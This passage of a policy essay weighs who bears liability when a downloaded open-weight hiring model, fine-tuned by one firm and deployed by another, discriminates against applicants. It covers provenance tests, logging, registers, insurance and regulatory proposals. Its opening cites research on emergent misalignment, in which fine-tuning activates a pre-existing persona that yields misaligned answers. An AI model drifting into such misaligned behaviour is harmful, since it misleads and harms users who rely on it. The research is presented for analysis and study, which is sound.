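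Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, B alone would be liable for this kind of harm, because A's model behaves well until B trains it. The technical evidence points less clearly to B alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern inside the model that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking it during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening it in the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterward.

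A's model contributes a weakness and B's data triggers it. I would still put most of the fault on B, if B could have found the problem by testing and avoided it by stopping training earlier. The case against A would be stronger if A knew of the weakness and left it out of the model card. Measuring the harm is also a matter of judgement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

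### C's own wording

C's contribution is the easiest to test because C controls everything the test requires. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) kept the models fixed and changed the wording of job adverts. Six open-weight models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, gave women lower recommendation scores when adverts used agentic language, which emphasises traits such as assertiveness. Communal language, which emphasises cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with large effects. Both researchers work for the recruitment company Recruit.

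Removing names from CVs may not solve C's problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models still inferred ethnicity from the languages on anonymised CVs and gender from hobbies. Asking the models to give reasons didn't reliably reduce the bias, and it made some models more biased. The study used invented CVs from Singapore, so its figures may not apply to C's applicants, but the models differed enough that C can't rely on somebody else's audit.

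C can run its past applications with and without the instruction about continuous experience. If the gap for people with career breaks disappears without the instruction, the instruction is at least a necessary part of the cause. If the gap stays, C should test B's version against A's. C may not welcome either result, and it chooses the test cases and the wording of the prompt that leaves out the instruction, so B would be right to ask to see the cases and the prompt.

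### Can C find out where the model came from?

The rerun method needs the right base model, and the records on public hubs often don't identify it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research showing that a small number of base architectures account for a very large share of models on Hugging Face, and that these models lack consistent version numbers and tracking of which model came from which. Software can recover some missing details from the configuration file that comes with the weights.

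Nearly all of the hub's most popular models have a model card, but documentation is much sparser across the hub as a whole. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of about two million models, with a median length of 238 words. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports an earlier count by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 models, of which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias.

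In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tried to turn these pages into formal records called AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components, such as its datasets and licence. They generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every record had the required basic fields, but fields such as those for limitations and responsible use were thinly filled or missing. A record can therefore pass an automated format check and still contain nothing about B's CVs.

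How easily C can get A's original model also depends on how B uploaded its work. Many fine-tuners publish an adapter, a small file of changes that runs on top of the unchanged base model. The adapter's configuration file normally names the base model, and C can switch the adapter off to run A's model alone. If B instead merged the changes into a full set of weights, C has to find A's model on its own.

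Technical tests can help when records don't show whether one model was built from another. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the same questions to both models and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. No fixed level of agreement proves that one came from the other, because heavy fine-tuning makes a model less like its parent. *Stemma* (2026) restricts the answers to a limited set of choices and compares where each model switches from one choice to another. Its developers report that this separates related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods, even after adaptation.

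These tests need only a model's answers, so they suit someone who uses a hosted service. C has both files and can also compare the weights directly if the two models have the same structure. But a match would show only that B's version was derived from A's. Another fine-tuner may have trained the model before B did, and could have introduced the bias. A match also wouldn't show whether B was careless. To judge that, a court would need B's training examples and an account of how B chose them.

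### What C's logs can show

C's logs can establish what the system did, provided they record enough to repeat the decision:

- the CV as the model received it, and the full prompt;
- a digital fingerprint of the weights, and the version of the software that ran them;
- the settings that control randomness;
- the score, the cut-off and the other applicants in the batch, because a place in the top 20 depends on who else applied;
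- what the recruiter saw and decided.

If C saved only the scores, it can calculate selection rates but can't rerun any decisions. The same is true if C replaced B's old model version with a new one and B has since removed the old one from the hub. Saving the model's explanations doesn't solve this, because they may not be the real reasons for its decisions, as Reed and colleagues point out.

Good logs can sometimes separate the causes without an experiment. Suppose C changed its prompt in March and installed a new version of B's weights in June. If the ratio between the groups fell in March and stayed level in June, the prompt is the likelier cause, unless a different kind of applicant began applying in March. C can check this by running February's applications through the March prompt. If C made both changes on the same day, the logs can't separate their effects, and C has to rerun applications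 with every combination of the old and new prompts and weights.

The rejected applicant doesn't have the prompt, the weights or the other candidates' scores, and C has little reason to volunteer a test that might count against it. Where the law lets a court presume a defect or a causal link, she may not need the test, and C has to produce it in its own defence.

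## What has been proposed to close the gaps?

Several proposals would each supply part of what a vendor does, but no single one would supply all of it. The liability bills in the US Congress and a revived AI Liability Directive would mainly change who pays after someone is harmed. Most proposals below would instead change what C can find out beforehand and whom it can turn to.

| Proposal | What it would supply | Who would pay |
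|---|---|---|
| Standard public documents and contract terms | Documentation | A and B |
| Joint testing and public registers | Test results, and a record of who changed what | Each company for its own tests; probably public funds for the registers |
| A "steward" role and a duty of care, as in EU cybersecurity law | Fault reports and fixes | Mostly whoever builds the model into a product |
| Duties for model hubs and cloud hosts | Notices of incidents and updates | The hub or host, and perhaps its customers |
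| Paid intermediaries | A contract, maintenance and a party to sue | C, through fees |
| Insurance | Money for compensation | C, through premiums |
| A US bar on Chinese models in sensitive work | A developer that American courts can reach | Contractors that have to switch, and taxpayers |

### One set of documents for every user

In his paper on information sharing, Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish whatever is neither sensitive nor specific to one customer, such as what the model is for and how it works, and state which version they are describing. They would then not have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Suppliers could share test results directly with C under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator or a trusted private company could check the most sensitive details, such as where the training data came from, and keep them secret.

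Schnurr thinks a contract could provide for the private checks. Sending information only to a regulator would need official guidance, because Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help C itself. He would base the documents on the template in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. C would probably need more than the template asks for, since the template covers models for every kind of use.

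The voluntary contract terms mentioned in the European Commission's *Recital 90* could support this. The EU already has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with separate versions for high-risk and other systems, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. But those clauses are written for purchases from an external supplier, and a public hospital that downloads B's weights has nobody to sign them with. Terms for open weights would have to be a standing offer that C accepts by registering. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain among the Commission's plans for 2026, and those guidelines could explain how such an offer would work.

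The main weakness is that A and B would pay for documents that mostly benefit C. Schnurr expects some market pressure, because companies that build high-risk systems have a reason to choose suppliers that help them comply. That pressure could influence A if it competes with other developers for users. But B earns nothing when C downloads its model, so it loses little if C chooses another one.

### Joint testing and public registers

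Hacker and Holweg propose federated compliance, in which everyone who shapes a model does part of the compliance work. A would test the base model on general benchmarks. B would repeat those tests on its fine-tuned version, look for differences, and add tests for ranking applicants. C would do the same after making its own changes. This works best if A cooperates, but it requires only access to the unmodified model, which C can usually download.

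Hacker and Holweg also propose two voluntary registers, one of which would store reference copies of base models. Storage is feasible, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a developer had not deposited a copy, a court could presume that its model was defective or that the developer was at fault. The developer could rebut this with its own records, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. They accept that the presumption would need new legislation.

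The other register would record the main features of modified models. It would help C more, because A's weights are already public while B's training examples and old versions may not be. But the proposed presumption applies only to original developers, so B would lose nothing by not registering. A similar presumption against commercial fine-tuners that register nothing would give B a reason to register, although it would have little effect if nobody could find B.

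Hacker and Holweg concede that the full process could be too expensive for small firms, which could instead scan for consequences, follow a code of conduct and fill in templates. This compromise is reasonable for B but poor for C, which would get the least detailed records from the suppliers it knows least about. B would also have less evidence to defend itself.

### Borrowing from cybersecurity law

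The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for most hardware and software on the market. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the Act largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities, but authorities cannot fine them for breaking these rules.

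Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer that builds the software into a product. It must exercise due diligence over every outside component, including free ones written by volunteers. If it finds a vulnerability, it must tell whoever maintains the component, fix its own product and share any fix it has written. The reporting duties began in September 2026, and most of the others start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring and credit take effect.

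Under a similar rule for AI, if C found that B's model marked people down for career gaps, C would have to tell B, and B could warn other users. The AI Act has no general duty like this. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the Act does not require developers of models without systemic risk to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on them.

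However, a bias is a tendency that appears over many cases, whereas a security flaw is usually a specific mistake that a programmer can describe, list in a public database and repair. C's remedy for a bias may be a new prompt that is useless to anyone else. The roles also fit the example badly, because A and B publish for business reasons and so neither would be a steward, though a non-profit that releases models might be. The Cyber Resilience Act covers only products that reach the market, so lawmakers would have to extend the duty of care to systems that organisations build for themselves, such as C's tool.

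### What could a hub do?

Meyers and colleagues find that the AI Act has no suitable role for model hubs, because it assumes that one company supplies another under a contract. Under the Act, a "distributor" supplies AI systems, but hubs mostly host models. Hubs don't fit the role of provider well either, because they did not train the models and could not describe how others did. They may count as suppliers under Article 25, but this is unclear.

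Hacker and Holweg would treat some platforms differently from others. They think a platform's role should depend partly on how far it supervises or selects its models. Hugging Face is mainly a repository, whereas Microsoft, with more than 1,700 models in its catalogue, and Google, with more than 130, also provide the computing power to run them. Hacker and Holweg would give hosts duties like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, including some moderation, public reports and a way for users to flag harm. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run commercial platforms, supported their project.

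Passing on warnings would take a hub much less work than checking models. Spending ten minutes on each of two million models would take about 330,000 hours, or roughly 200 years for one full-time employee, and ten minutes is far too short to find a hiring bias. If A discovered a fault, the hub could notify every account that had downloaded the model or a version derived from it.

Notices would replace one of the vendor's most useful functions, but they would not reach people who downloaded the model without an account or got a copy elsewhere. They would also fail to reach C if B never named A's model as its base, so hubs would have to require uploaders to name the model they started from. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on using a model also often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

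### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues describe platforms as the places where outsiders can inspect a model after release. Their framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, takes the risk management methods that developers use for closed models and adapts them to open weights. It covers only models about as capable as the best available.

The framework sorts planned releases into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. For a yellow-zone model, the developer can give vetted researchers access first, offer only a hosted version, or release in stages. Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. Security partners evaluated the model first, the company then widened access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

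Because published weights can't be recalled, Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most harmful version of a model that others could make, as well as the version they plan to release. They also favour removing dangerous material from the training data, since safeguards added later are often easy to strip out. Their main concerns are cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation. Although their framework doesn't ask for it, a developer could apply the worst-case method to fairness by fine-tuning its own model on slightly biased hiring data and publishing how quickly the model became biased.

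It also says that fine-tuners, hosts and deploying organisations all need their own risk controls, but it describes responsibility for harmful modifications made after release as an "open question". Transparency and outside scrutiny are meant to make up for some of this uncertainty. They may help people find a dangerous model, but they don't give an injured person anyone to claim compensation from. Z.AI also has an interest in the answer, because it could be liable if the law made developers responsible.

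B's case is even harder because B meant no harm. The framework acknowledges that fine-tuning can cause accidental damage, but it doesn't specify who should be accountable for it.

### Paying someone to be the vendor

C could pay a company to take responsibility for a free model. Software firms have done this for decades with Linux, the free operating system, by selling tested versions, updates and support. IBM does something similar with its Granite models. Anyone can download them, but IBM offers its paying customers protection against intellectual property claims.

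How much responsibility moves depends on what C buys. A company that sells C a finished tool normally takes over the roles of provider and manufacturer, but a company that only hosts the weights does not.

An intermediary can also spread the cost of testing. If it costs €300,000 to validate a triage tool properly, a hundred hospitals sharing an intermediary would pay €3,000 each instead of the full amount. Each hospital would still have to check the tool on its own patients, but that costs much less than validating it from scratch.

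The drawback is that C would again rely on a vendor, which may cap its liability by contract and may need access to C's data. Intermediaries will also prefer popular base models to the work of a small firm like B. An intermediary that wanted a hiring tool could avoid the problem of B's missing records by fine-tuning A's model on examples it had collected itself, but it would still know little about A's training data.

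### Can insurance cover a model nobody sold?

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for those who operate high-risk AI, backed by compulsory insurance. It suggested liability limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses. The European Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review when it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn.

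Insurance would help most where B has vanished and C cannot afford the claim. An insurer might also demand logs and bias tests before agreeing to cover C, and could check them more often than a regulator would. Employers can already buy policies that cover discrimination claims, and the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. But some insurers are limiting their cover for AI, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

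Insurers have little experience of such losses, and open weights make them harder to insure because many customers may run the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim each year. It should expect to pay about €10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than €20 million less than one year in 500. But if every hospital runs A's weights and the only risk is one shared fault, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay €1 billion in a single year. It could limit how many customers it covers with the same base model, if C knew which model it was using.

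Insurance also does nothing for an applicant who wants to know why C rejected her, and in many places it cannot cover fines.

### Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive work

The Republican chairmen of the two House committees would deal with the developer's distance by excluding its models. Their November report makes 12 recommendations, which according to Smalley include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure functions, a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and an American open-weight initiative.

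The chairmen's argument is mostly about national security. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. It adds that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and pass it on in other products. The report also warns that, according to an American developer, Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

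Acting early would probably cost less than replacing models later. It might also help C's patients or applicants, because an American developer is easier to sue and question under oath. But Apache 2.0 has the same terms whatever the developer's nationality, so American weights released under it come with no more support than Chinese ones. The chairmen themselves find that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies want. Their investigation considered whether American firms are being forced to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026)).

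A ban might not cover most regulated decisions either. The US government counts health care and financial services as critical infrastructure, but a triage tool or credit model would be affected only if it served a "sensitive" function. An employer without federal contracts could continue as before. A ban also wouldn't stop attackers from using the models. The report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

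The AI bill of materials is more useful for accountability than the bar. If it recorded every base model and fine-tuner accurately, C could trace a fault regardless of which country A was in. Records on public hubs often still lack the detail needed to do this.

### The case against heavier rules

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights. As Slater summarises it, they argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. They asked lawmakers to address real risks with targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia sells chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out computers for them, so both benefit when more companies use open weights.

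The letter's signatories still make a good point about control, because C would lose its freedom to test and run a model in-house if heavy duties led developers to stop publishing their models. Most of the proposals above are targeted measures that they could accept, although the House bar is harder to reconcile with the letter.

Slater's main example is a 2025 California law on checking users' ages, which required operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and pass an age range to apps. This suits Apple or Microsoft, which control their systems and have user accounts, but some versions of Linux are maintained by volunteers and have no central accounts. The law seemed to cover even people who had only contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules to exclude mere components and anyone who distributes an operating system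 under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

Slater concludes that duties should match what each party knows and controls, not that everything released openly should be exempt. The revised California rule follows this principle only roughly, because it depends on the licence, and a large company can use the same licence as a volunteer. The mismatch may do little harm for age checks, since most people use systems from companies that still have to comply. It matters more for a hiring model, because the information C needs may exist only in A's and B's records.

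Under Slater's principle, A should not have to police how employers use its weights, because it cannot control that use. But it could be asked to describe its training data and known faults, since it knows about them and can write them down without controlling C. B could likewise be asked to describe its CVs. The AI Act's open-source exemption instead removes A's duty to give builders this information, because A published the weights.
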